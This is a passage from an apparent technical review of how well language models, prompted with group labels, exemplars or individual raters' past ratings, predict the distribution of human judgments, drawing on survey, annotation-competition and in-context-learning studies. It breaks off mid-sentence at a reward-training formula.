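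Chat training makes the problem worse. On five simple target distributions, the base versions of three small models missed by an average total variation distance of 0.19 to 0.20, and the instruction-tuned versions missed by 0.34 to 0.54. The developers of the OLMo 2 family released a copy of the model from each stage of training, and the error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the next three stages. More training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a version of Qwen 2.5 with extensive extra training on code sampled no worse than its base model.

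Jang and colleagues suggest that rewards for single answers select for this behavior. If the model gives answer k with probability pₖ and that answer's reward is rₖ, the expected reward is Σ pₖrₖ. This sum is largest when all the probability is on the best-rewarded answer, so a model that varied its answers as people do would get less reward on average. But rewards can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's instruction-tuned model also samples much worse than its base model, and public descriptions of its training mention only imitation of example answers, not reinforcement learning.

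A model can avoid the difficulty by stating percentages, because a single answer then contains the whole distribution. Even a model that always gives its one best reply can write "70% A, 30% B."

The difference is large on real surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 personas, one call per persona, and compared the pooled answers with the real ones. The total variation distance between them was 0.46. It was 0.22 when they asked for the percentages in a single request, without personas. When they repeated some of the persona calls 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, stating them was more accurate than sampling answers, with a distance of 0.339 compared with 0.494.

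Some uses need an answer from each simulated person. For these, the researchers shuffled the answer options and reworded the question between calls, which cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans on each question also tracked the real gap more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety wasn't just noise.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that most general-purpose models are more accurate when they give a distribution directly than when they are sampled repeatedly. The main exception is models specially trained to predict human behavior. One such model, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled but last when it gave percentages. So a developer who needs individual verdicts that vary as people's do may get better results from a differently trained model than from a better prompt.

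### Newer models in more countries

Exemplars help less, and less reliably, in repeats with newer models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared a country label alone with the label plus five exemplars on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, stated percentages. The table gives the average similarity to the real answers, 1 − EMD/(K − 1), for the two countries the paper reports in detail.

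| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No information, in English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Label, in English | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Label and exemplars, in English | 0.860 | 0.858 |
| Label, in the country's language | 0.859 | 0.877 |
| Label and exemplars, in the country's language | 0.877 | 0.890 |

English exemplars helped seven of the eight models with China but made five of them worse on Germany. GPT-5's score barely rose for China, from 0.895 to 0.900, and fell for Germany, from 0.913 to 0.898. This is similar to GPT-4's result on American opinion, where five examples helped little because the model already predicted the group well. Translating the prompt worked as well as adding exemplars for China and better for Germany, and it requires no data about the group's opinions. Combining the two methods also worked well.

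*Speak vs. Know* tested both kinds of prompt on six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It reports a score equal to the rate of agreement with the model's own top answer minus the total variation distance. For token probabilities, the agreement is 100% by definition, so the distance is 1 minus the score. Exemplars reduced the average distance on books from 0.605 to 0.560, and all six models improved. The average distance fell from 0.457 to 0.437 on world opinion but rose from 0.458 to 0.497 on American opinion, where every model got worse.

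The loss on American opinion may come more from the format than from the exemplars. Token probabilities exaggerate whichever answer leads, so a small change in the model's estimate can produce a large change in total variation. Average similarity measured by earth mover's distance fell by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues also used the five most similar questions, without Meister and colleagues' step of selecting for distinct answer shares.

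### Using the same answers to correct the model afterwards

A developer with a few real distributions can use them to correct the model's output instead of putting them in the prompt, as Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They fitted a regression that predicts the percentage of people who gave an answer from the percentage the model gave it, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. If a model tends to give 60% where the real figure is 40%, the fitted regression reduces its high percentages. Group Preference Optimization, which trains a separate module on groups' answers, also keeps the data out of the model's prompt.

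The researchers gave the same five answered questions either to the regression or to the model as examples. The table shows how similar the stated percentages were to the real ones on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over five models.

| Survey | Group label? | Model alone | With exemplars | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and health | No | 82.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Science and health | Yes | 84.0 | 79.1 | 87.4 |
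| American opinion | No | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| American opinion | Yes | 83.4 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| World values | No | 74.6 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| World values | Yes | 75.9 | 79.1 | 83.1 |

Exemplars improved the averages on all three surveys when the prompt had no label, but made them worse on two of the three when it had one. By contrast, Meister and colleagues found gains from adding exemplars to a label, but their exemplars were different. Kambhatla and colleagues drew theirs at random from all combinations of group and question, so a prompt about one group could contain another group's answers to unrelated questions.

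There is also reason to doubt that the exemplars caused the whole loss, because Claude 3.5 lost almost as much without them. When its prompt included a label, adding exemplars lowered its score on American opinion from 91.9 to 79.7. Asking it to reason step by step instead, without exemplars, lowered the score to 80.3. The researchers noticed that this reasoning sometimes exaggerated a real difference between groups, for example by dwelling on men's greater confidence in their scientific knowledge.

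The gains without a label are uneven too. On science and health, the entire improvement came from the small OLMo 2 model, which rose from 59.8 to 81.1, while the average of the other four fell slightly. On world values, the other four gained almost 9 points and OLMo 2 lost 2.

Correction was clearly better when the models gave one answer at a time and the researchers pooled five answers into a distribution. Without a label, exemplars left the three survey averages between 63 and 75, and correction raised them to between 81 and 89. This fits the finding that chat-trained models can't sample well, since exemplars give a model more information but don't make its answers vary. However, the regression uses only the percentages, not the question. It can correct a judge that consistently exaggerates, but if a judge wrongly predicts that churchgoers object more to one reply than to another, the regression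 can't use the text of the replies to reverse the order.

### Communities with opposed values

Most of these surveys divide people by party, race, sex or country. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used communities that people join because of their outlook or interests. It grouped 60 Reddit forums into pairs with contrasting views, such as r/atheism with r/Christianity and r/Parenting with r/Childfree. Thirteen models had to answer multiple-choice questions as a member of each community would. The prompt contained the forum's name, twelve examples, both or neither. Each example was an open-ended question with a reply typical of the community.

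For nearly all the models, exemplars on the same topic as the test question worked better than either no information or exemplars on other topics. Adding the forum's name helped the Qwen and Llama models further. The two Claude models did best with the name alone, which suggests that they already had good information about the communities. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly with every prompt. The best models reached about 65% accuracy, compared with 81% for people familiar with Reddit. Religion was one of the easier subjects, and the top models scored above 70% on it when they had exemplars on the topic.

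The advantage of exemplars on the same topic is probably inflated. GPT-4o wrote the exemplars, the test questions and the answer key from samples of 50 forum comments, producing three exemplar questions and two test questions from each sample. The twelve exemplars on a topic therefore come from the same four samples as its test questions, and some may practically contain the answer. This overlap can't explain Claude's success with the name alone, so that result is more persuasive.

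Four people familiar with Reddit checked a sample of the answer key and mostly agreed with it (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.815). But the exemplars are GPT-4o's summaries of what a community thinks, not its members' own judgments. Each question also has only one correct answer per community, so a model gets no credit for predicting how much the members of r/Christianity disagree with each other.

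## Showing the judge one member's past judgments

A developer might have forty ratings from each of fifty churchgoers, all on different replies. With only one rating per reply, the developer can't put answer percentages in the prompt, but can have the judge imitate one churchgoer at a time and average the results. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from models that predict how a particular annotator will rate a new text, which is close to what a judge does. But in most of these experiments, researchers also trained the model on the task, so a judge without that training may do worse.

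### What a rater's past ratings are worth

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much past ratings, written value profiles and demographics each improve a model's predictions of a person's ratings. They fine-tuned (further trained) several copies of Gemma 2, a base model with 9 billion parameters, on the same ratings. One copy received only the item, and each of the others also received one kind of information about the rater. The researchers trained the copies on half the raters and tested them on the other half.

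The loss on a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a description g of the raters is the drop in average loss when the model receives it:

I(g) = (average of −ln p without g) − (average of −ln p with g).

The unit of usable information is the nat. Suppose a model gives a churchgoer's actual rating a probability of 0.40 when it has no information about her, and 0.50 when it has her past ratings. The loss falls from 0.916 to 0.693, so her past ratings supplied 0.223 nats. The information is called "usable" because it counts only if this particular model can use it. A description that misleads the model scores below zero.

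The table shows results for the four large datasets. Prompts included up to 32 past ratings, or up to 16 for the chatbot conversations.

| What people rated | Loss with no information | All demographics | Written profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American survey questions | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hate speech in online comments | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
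| Moral judgments | 0.852 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 |

Past ratings supplied the most information on all four datasets. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 62.3% on the survey and from 71.8% to 77.0% on the chatbot conversations. But a lot of uncertainty remains, with about 85% of the original loss left on each of the first three datasets. Nobody knows how much of this loss a better model could remove, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

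The written profiles, which came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept between 71% and 94% of the information in the past ratings. These figures may slightly overstate how well the profiles work, since Gemini summarized all of a rater's earlier ratings, including any that didn't fit into the longest prompt. The quality of the summary also matters. On the chatbot conversations, predictions were worse with profiles by two smaller Gemma models than with no information at all. One advantage of a profile is that the churchgoer can read and correct it.

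Each "rater" in the last row of the table is a single value, right, or duty rather than a person, and the ratings record whether an action is moral from that point of view. Naming the value supplied 0.358 nats, more than 32 exemplars did. So if a judge is supposed to apply one principle, stating the principle may work better than illustrating it. But churchgoers hold many values at once, and no short phrase describes how they weigh them.

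The other two datasets were much smaller. In one, people chose the better of two chatbot replies, which is the closest task in all six datasets to a judge's job. Eight past choices supplied only 0.009 nats and raised accuracy from 56.6% to 58.0%, which is within the noise. The dataset has about six choices per person, and Sorensen and colleagues suspect that their model had too little data to learn from. It is therefore still unclear whether past choices between replies predict future ones.

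### Where labels keep up

The American survey is the one dataset where demographics beat the written profile. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to political affiliation, and their detailed figures support this explanation. Self-described ideology alone supplied 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while race, sex, income, education and marital status supplied at most 0.004 each.

Past answers still beat demographic traits on this survey if there are enough of them. Four past answers supplied 0.081 nats, eight 0.117, sixteen 0.143 and thirty-two 0.158. The full set of eleven demographic traits supplied 0.128, so a developer needs between eight and sixteen past answers to beat it. Adding the demographics to the written profile brought the total to 0.158, as much as thirty-two answers, so a developer who has both should probably use both. Ideology, like the attitudes in some of the survey personas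 described earlier, is closer to a past judgment than to a trait such as age.

The same problem complicates a test of models without special training. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used the votes of 5,775 members of a debate website. Nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted whether a member would agree with a new proposition. Their average macro F1, on which guessing gets about 50, was 50.5 with no information about the member, 56.0 with the member's demographics (including political and religious ideology), 56.5 with the member's earlier votes (about sixteen on average) and 57.8 with both.

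The half-point advantage of past judgments is very small, and it varied by subject. Past judgments helped much more than demographics on travel and cars, but about the same or slightly less on politics. A developer whose group is defined by its politics therefore shouldn't expect much from replacing an ideological label with a few past judgments, at least with small models.

The prompts also included all of a member's earlier votes, even irrelevant ones, which may have made the exemplars less useful. For example, a prediction about God might have to rely on an opinion about the X-Men. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts better with five of a user's comments on similar matters than with demographics or with many or all of the user's posts.

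### The system that won the competition

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition compared many such methods on the same data. Fifteen teams predicted ratings for up to four datasets (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In these datasets, annotators had judged whether a reply on social media was ironic, how sarcastic a response was on a scale from 1 to 6, how closely two questions paraphrased each other from −5 to 5, and whether one sentence followed from another. Teams could predict each annotator's rating, the distribution of ratings for each item, or both.

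Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks. Its prompt contains a description of the task, the annotator's demographics, as many of that annotator's past ratings as fit into 3,000 tokens, chosen at random, and finally the new item. This allowed about 16 examples for irony, 29 each for sarcasm and inference, and 35 for paraphrase. The model is the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model with two rounds of extra training. The first, Spectrum Tuning, uses more than 40 other datasets to make the model better at learning from examples in its prompt. The second uses the competition's training data in the same format.

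Sorensen and Choi then removed one part of the system at a time. The table shows the error in predicting individual annotators' labels and ratings. For irony and inference, the error is the share of wrong labels, and for sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average distance from the true rating as a fraction of the scale.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
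| Without demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| With only one exemplar | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Without either round of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Always the most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Removing the demographics made a statistically significant difference only on irony, and the difference was small. Cutting the exemplars to one made the predictions worse on every dataset, especially paraphrase, where the average error rose from about 1.2 points to 2.2. The model evidently relied on the ratings in the prompt, although it could in principle have used what it had learned in training about each annotator. The paraphrase data came from only four annotators, the model had trained on hundreds of ratings by each, and the prompt included the annotator's identifier.

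The irony results are less encouraging for someone with an off-the-shelf judge. Without the extra training, the model got 33.6% of labels wrong even with the same exemplars, which is worse than always giving the most common label. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size, got 31.2% wrong, barely beating that baseline. On paraphrase and inference, the untrained model did about as well as the full system.

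Exemplars may help so much on paraphrase partly because they reveal how a person uses the scale. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the four annotators chose 0 far more often than the others. The models tended to reproduce this pattern, and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. People can differ in many such habits on an eleven-point scale, but in hardly any on a yes-or-no question about irony. Learning these habits may be of little use for a judge that gives training feedback, because a constant difference in harshness has no effect on the training method described earlier.

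Ignatev and colleagues came second overall by prompting alone, with ten past ratings per annotator. GPT-4o got about 30% of the irony labels wrong, close to Opt-ICL's 28.9%, and its error on sarcasm was 0.172. So a strong general-purpose model can come close to a specially trained one. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on irony than always predicting the most common label would. They attribute this to the models' weak support for some of the dataset's nine languages. The team didn't test prompts without past ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings helped GPT-4o.

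A team called twinhter beat Opt-ICL on two datasets by training a small model of an older type on pairs of texts and annotators. Its errors were 0.080 on paraphrase and 0.124 on inference, both well below Opt-ICL's. Those datasets have only four annotators, with 350 to 400 training ratings each, and Opt-ICL's prompt held at most 41 of them. A developer with hundreds of ratings from each of a few people may get better results by training a model on all of them than by putting some of them in a prompt.

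Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that all the competition's test annotators also appeared in its training data. The results therefore can't show how well Opt-ICL would work for a churchgoer it had never encountered. Sorensen and colleagues' experiments included new people, and exemplars still helped.

### Why training teaches a model people, not groups

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on many ratings from people with known demographics could then predict a group's judgments, such as what Black women or young graduates find offensive, given only the group's label. It used about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. The tasks included rating intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, on which labelled judges had mixed results, as well as sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the text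 alone, the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or the text with an arbitrary identifier such as "annotator 72".

Demographics improved predictions of how familiar annotators would rate new texts, and identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifier made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither demographics nor identifiers gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone. An identifier can't help with someone the model hasn't seen, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned anything general about the groups.

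Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognize individuals. The intimacy data, for example, contain just one Black man aged 30 to 34 with a graduate degree. If he tends to give low ratings, the model can learn to associate his description with low ratings, which improves its predictions of his other ratings. The same data contain sixteen white women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees. Their rating habits differ, so the model can learn from their shared description only what they have in common, which may be very little. The results fit this explanation, since demographics helped most with annotators whose combination of traits was unique and brought no consistent gain for those with common combinations.

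Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) had earlier found the opposite in *When the Majority is Wrong*, where they predicted how offensive annotators would find online comments on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 from the text alone and 0.92 with an annotator identifier. It fell to 0.79 with demographics, and to 0.69 with demographics plus a short survey about the annotator's experience of toxic content online.

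The model may have recognized individual annotators, which could explain part of this result too. Fleisig and colleagues held out comments rather than people, so the model could be tested on annotators it had trained on, and fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator. But recognition can't easily explain all of the result, because a version with only three facts about each annotator (race, social media use, and whether they considered toxic comments a problem) also reached 0.79, and on average 31 annotators shared each combination. However, when Sorensen and colleagues used ratings from the same original dataset and tested on people the model hadn't trained on, nearly the same demographic and survey information supplied only 0.003 nats. They trained on far fewer ratings, so the disagreement isn't fully settled. Still, it seems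 unwise to rely on demographics to predict a new person's ratings, except where they include politics.

This is a good argument for putting past ratings in the prompt when a judge has to represent new adherents. An identifier works only for people in the training data, but a prompt can include anyone's ratings.

### From single members to the group's opinion

Predictions for individuals become a prediction for the group by averaging. The developer collects past ratings from a sample of members and writes one prompt for each member, containing that person's ratings followed by the new item. The judge runs on every prompt, and the developer records the probability it gives to each possible answer. The estimate for the group is

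P(y | x, group) = Σ wᵢ P(y | x, Eₙ(rᵢ)),

where Eₙ(rᵢ) is the set of n past ratings by member i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If the sample represents the group well, all the weights are equal.

Suppose the judge predicts how four churchgoers would rate the reply about living together. The figures are invented.

| | Not at all | Slightly | Fairly | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
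| Ben | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Carol | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| David | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The churchgoers' actual distribution in the earlier example was 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15, so the total variation distance is only about 0.08. Counting each member's most likely answer as a vote would give 0, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, for a distance of 0.20. Counting votes this way leaves out the chance that Anna doesn't mind the reply at all.

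Averaging probabilities is the right choice if they are well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 30% are correct about 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues' fine-tuned models nearly were, but an off-the-shelf judge may not be. If its predictions for each person are too evenly spread, the average will be too, and the votes can correct some of that. After trying several combinations on practice data, Sorensen and Choi submitted the averaged probabilities for irony and paraphrase, and an equal mixture of the averaged probabilities and the votes for sarcasm and inference.

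The top three systems in the competition all built their distributions from predictions for individuals. Exemplars improved Opt-ICL's distributions as well as its individual predictions. With the full prompt instead of one exemplar, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.85 steps to 0.75 on sarcasm and from 2.27 to 1.20 on paraphrase. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that identifiers brought predicted distributions closer to the real ones, mainly on texts the annotators disagreed on. But on irony, a team that ignored the annotators and trained a model to predict the distribution directly tied with Opt-ICL for first place.

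These tests are easier in one important respect than the developer's real problem, which is to use fifty churchgoers to represent millions who have rated nothing. For each item, Opt-ICL averaged its predictions for the people who had rated that item, usually about five, and the competition compared the result with those same people's ratings. Fleisig and colleagues did much the same when they predicted how members of the group that a comment targets would rate it, and cut the error in the average rating from 0.76 to 0.59.

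Sorensen and colleagues came closer to that situation. For each item, they sampled 100 value profiles written without that item and used them to predict how often two raters would agree about it. The predictions correlated with actual agreement on all three datasets, but explained less than 20% of its variation. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the human data, since about five ratings per item give only a rough measure of agreement.

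Averaging removes errors only when they differ from member to member. If the judge overestimates how offensive a reply is for every churchgoer, the average has the same error. Ignatev and colleagues noticed another kind of shared error. Their models often predicted unanimous agreement on texts that divided people. In one exchange, someone reminisces about silver rupees and half annas, and gets the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators, but not all, found this ironic. If the judge classifies such a reply as straightforward, it will predict the same answer for everyone, and adding more people won't make its predictions show the disagreement.

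### When the members don't represent the group

Fifty churchgoers who rate replies for money may differ from churchgoers in general. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that crowd workers are unrepresentative of most populations a researcher might care about. It also notes that the average of a few ratings tends to be further from the population's average than the average of many.

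Using more members reduces the second problem. If the true average probability of "very" is 0.21, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.20 with four randomly chosen members and at most 0.04 with a hundred.

But a larger sample does not fix the first problem. Suppose half of all churchgoers are under 50 and resemble Anna and Ben, while the older half resemble Carol and David. If a website recruits 90 younger members and 10 older ones, the average becomes 0.18, 0.52, 0.22 and 0.08. The estimated share who find the reply very objectionable drops from 21% to 8%. Recruiting a thousand people in the same proportions would give the same estimate but make it look more precise.

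Weights can correct this. Each older member should count for 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one for 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, which restores the original average after rescaling but makes the estimate noisier. By the usual formula from survey statistics, (Σw)²/Σw², the hundred weighted members give only about as precise an estimate as 36 randomly chosen ones, because ten people carry half the total weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the same idea to training data. Models that detect offensive language did worse after training on ratings from an unrepresentative pool of annotators. Repeating existing ratings so that the pool matched the population improved the models' calibration and required no new ratings.

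The weights have to use traits that are related to the ratings, and the usual demographics often aren't. Sorensen and colleagues sorted raters of the chatbot conversations by their judgments into two clusters, roughly the tolerant and the sensitive. Knowing a rater's cluster gave 0.064 nats of information, compared with 0.002 for the rater's country. When they used four clusters, these were spread almost evenly across every demographic category. If tolerant people were more willing to sign up as annotators, weighting by age, race or country would leave the bias in place. To correct it, a developer would have to know what proportion of the whole group is tolerant. No census records this, so a random sample of churchgoers would have to rate at least a few of the same replies.

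## How a model updates on examples, and why chat training weakens it

Exemplars from churchgoers are useful only if they change the judge's rating. The size of the change depends on the model's prior expectations and how strong they were. The standard account of this comes from probability theory. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a language model uses the start of a prompt as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing, and predicts the rest accordingly.

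### A guess about whose judgments these are

Suppose the model has two hypotheses about the ratings in its prompt. Under c they come from churchgoers, and under c′ they come from a typical chatbot user. The model's prior is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before any exemplars. Bayes' rule says how a set of exemplars x should change the odds:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

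The last term is the evidence, which measures how much more likely churchgoers are than typical users to give these ratings. If the prior for churchgoers is 1% and they are twice as likely as typical users to give the rating in each exemplar, the probability that the rater is a churchgoer rises to 24% after five exemplars, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The curve is S-shaped, with most of the change in the middle. Lowering the prior from 1% to 0.01% delays the rise by only about seven exemplars.

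Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B and two similar models. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, answered in the character of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on data left out of the fit. The one adjustment it needed was to let the evidence from N examples grow in proportion to N raised to a power below 1, so that later examples count for less than early ones.

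The researchers chose characters they expected the model to imitate almost perfectly within 128 exemplars, and churchgoers are much less uniform than a caricature of a psychopath. A more basic limit is that, in this version of the theory, exemplars only help the model identify a group it has already learned about. Once they have identified the raters as churchgoers, the model predicts whatever it already associates with churchgoers, as it would if given a group label. Exemplars can do better than a label only if the model learns something new about churchgoers from them.

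### What a firm expectation costs

An invented case shows how that could work. The judge expects a group to approve of 80% of chatbot replies, and the group really approves of 40%. The judge treats its expectation as if it had already seen s exemplars, 80% of them approvals. After n real exemplars, its estimate is

(0.8s + 0.4n) / (s + n).

| Real exemplars | Estimate if s = 20 | Estimate if s = 200 |
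|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The remaining error is 0.4 × s/(s + n), so halving it takes s exemplars. A prior that is ten times as firm needs ten times as many. That is a much larger increase than in the two-hypothesis case, where a prior a hundred times smaller required only seven more exemplars. If chat training makes a judge's expectations firmer in this sense, a handful of exemplars will have almost no effect, but several hundred might still work.

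Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small models against the same formula, with heads and tails in place of approval and disapproval. Every model initially gave heads too high a probability. Telling base models how often the coin landed heads barely changed this, and they still put the probability at roughly 60–80%. Showing them a sequence of flips worked better. Three flips helped, but even a hundred didn't remove the error completely. The researchers attribute most of the error to bad priors and little to bad updating.

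The models also discounted old flips. In the best-fitting formula, each new flip multiplies the weight of everything before it by a factor γ. For Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88 in the base version and 0.47 in the instruction-tuned version. The total weight of the evidence can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 8.4 flips for the base model and 1.9 for the instruction-tuned one. The last flip makes up 53% of the instruction-tuned model's estimate. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar drop, but in Mistral 7B instruction tuning raised γ from 0.69 to 0.91. A judge that discounted exemplars as steeply as the instruction-tuned Llama would gain almost nothing from having hundreds of them in its prompt. However, the coin's bias changed halfway through the test sequence, so recent flips were more informative than old ones, which isn't true of churchgoers' ratings.

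The biggest omission in the toy formula is that exemplars concern different items. Suppose half of the exemplars are replies about money and half are replies about couples living together, and the group approves of 70% of the replies about money but only 10% of those about living together. For a new reply about living together, the formula predicts the overall rate of 40%, when the right figure is 10%. A competent judge would give more weight to the exemplars that resemble the new reply, so n should count only the relevant exemplars. There may be two or three of these in a prompt with a hundred exemplars.

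Language models have a mechanism for finding relevant examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a sentence after up to twelve labelled examples. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, store the type of each example sentence alongside the label that follows it. Other heads then compare the new sentence with the stored types and copy the labels that match. The total attention each of these heads gives to the matches is roughly fixed, so additional matching examples split that total rather than increase it.

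Gao and Gao studied sentences of two clearly distinct types, a far simpler case than rating advice, but two of their results bear on chat training. When the labels are ordinary words, the prediction depends partly on the examples and partly on the words' usual meaning, and the influence of that usual meaning doesn't pass through this lookup. The lookup heads also still work after instruction tuning. Chat training therefore probably doesn't destroy a model's ability to look up examples, and its effect more likely comes from whatever competes with the examples.

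### Drawing out an ability and overriding an expectation

A base model may need a few solved examples before it translates a sentence properly, even though it learned both languages in training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of examples capability elicitation. Churchgoers' ratings instead give the model information it lacks, which may contradict its predictions. The paper calls a model's ability to use such information in-context steerability, meaning how far the information in the prompt overrides what the model would otherwise predict.

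They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of such tasks. Many of the tasks used one person's opinions or ratings, with that person's earlier answers as examples. Everything had to fit into 1,024 tokens, so the results apply to few-shot prompts. For the instruction-tuned models, they tried three prompt formats and kept the best.

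Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons (each one model on one task) and raised it in 7. On eight tests of ordinary abilities, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Instruction-tuned models can evidently still use examples, but they do worse when the examples have to change the answer.

The World Values Survey task shows how much chat training weakens a model's ability to update on examples. The models predicted a person's next answer from up to 21 of that person's earlier answers. Accuracy is in percent, and loss is the average of −ln p, as in the earlier experiments with individual raters. The Spectrum columns show models with the researchers' own training.

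| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: instruction-tuned | Accuracy: Spectrum | Loss: base | Loss: instruction-tuned | Loss: Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |

Instruction tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, but it made the probabilities much worse. The base Gemma's loss of 1.50 means that it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of e^−1.50, or 22%. The instruction-tuned version typically gave it less than 2%. The average gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.015 to 0.223. So the main harm on this task is overconfidence. A developer with access to the token probabilities could reduce it by flattening them, as Meister and colleagues did with GPT-4, but this wouldn't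 restore the lost accuracy.

These scores average over every number of exemplars from one upward, so a low score could mean that a model started from a worse expectation or that it learned less from each exemplar. The Spectrum Tuning comparison doesn't separate these two explanations. The formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) does, because it has separate terms for the prior and for learning efficiency.

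Two of the seven gains came from predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the task closest to a judge's. With up to three past choices in the prompt, instruction tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6% but lowered Qwen's from 52.0% to 46.3%. Chat training optimizes models for preferences of this kind, so it may give them a better starting point. A base model therefore won't necessarily make the better judge. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests without examples, base models were also further from real annotators than instruction-tuned ones.

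### What chat training changes

Sorensen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning creates priors too strong for examples to override, or gives models too much practice on tasks with a single right answer. They didn't test either explanation. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) offers another explanation, that models learn to rely less on context because many requests in instruction datasets can be answered without the context the user supplies.

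*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) separates two effects in small models built for the purpose. In the original training data, a quarter of the sequences followed a certain kind of rule. Further training without those sequences lowered the model's prior for such a rule to about one in 25 million, and the model then took seven more steps to recognize one. That delay was no longer than Bayes' rule requires with such a prior, so the updating itself still worked. Training on a reward for correct answers instead of accurate probabilities did not change the prior, but it multiplied the log-odds of the predictions by eight to ten. At a factor of eight, a prediction of 60% becomes 96%.

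The large models' results on the World Values Survey, with a small loss of accuracy and severe overconfidence, look more like the effect of the reward. But a shifted prior probably matters too when chat training favors one side of a question. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how this happens with the standard formula for reward training. The best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

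π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)),

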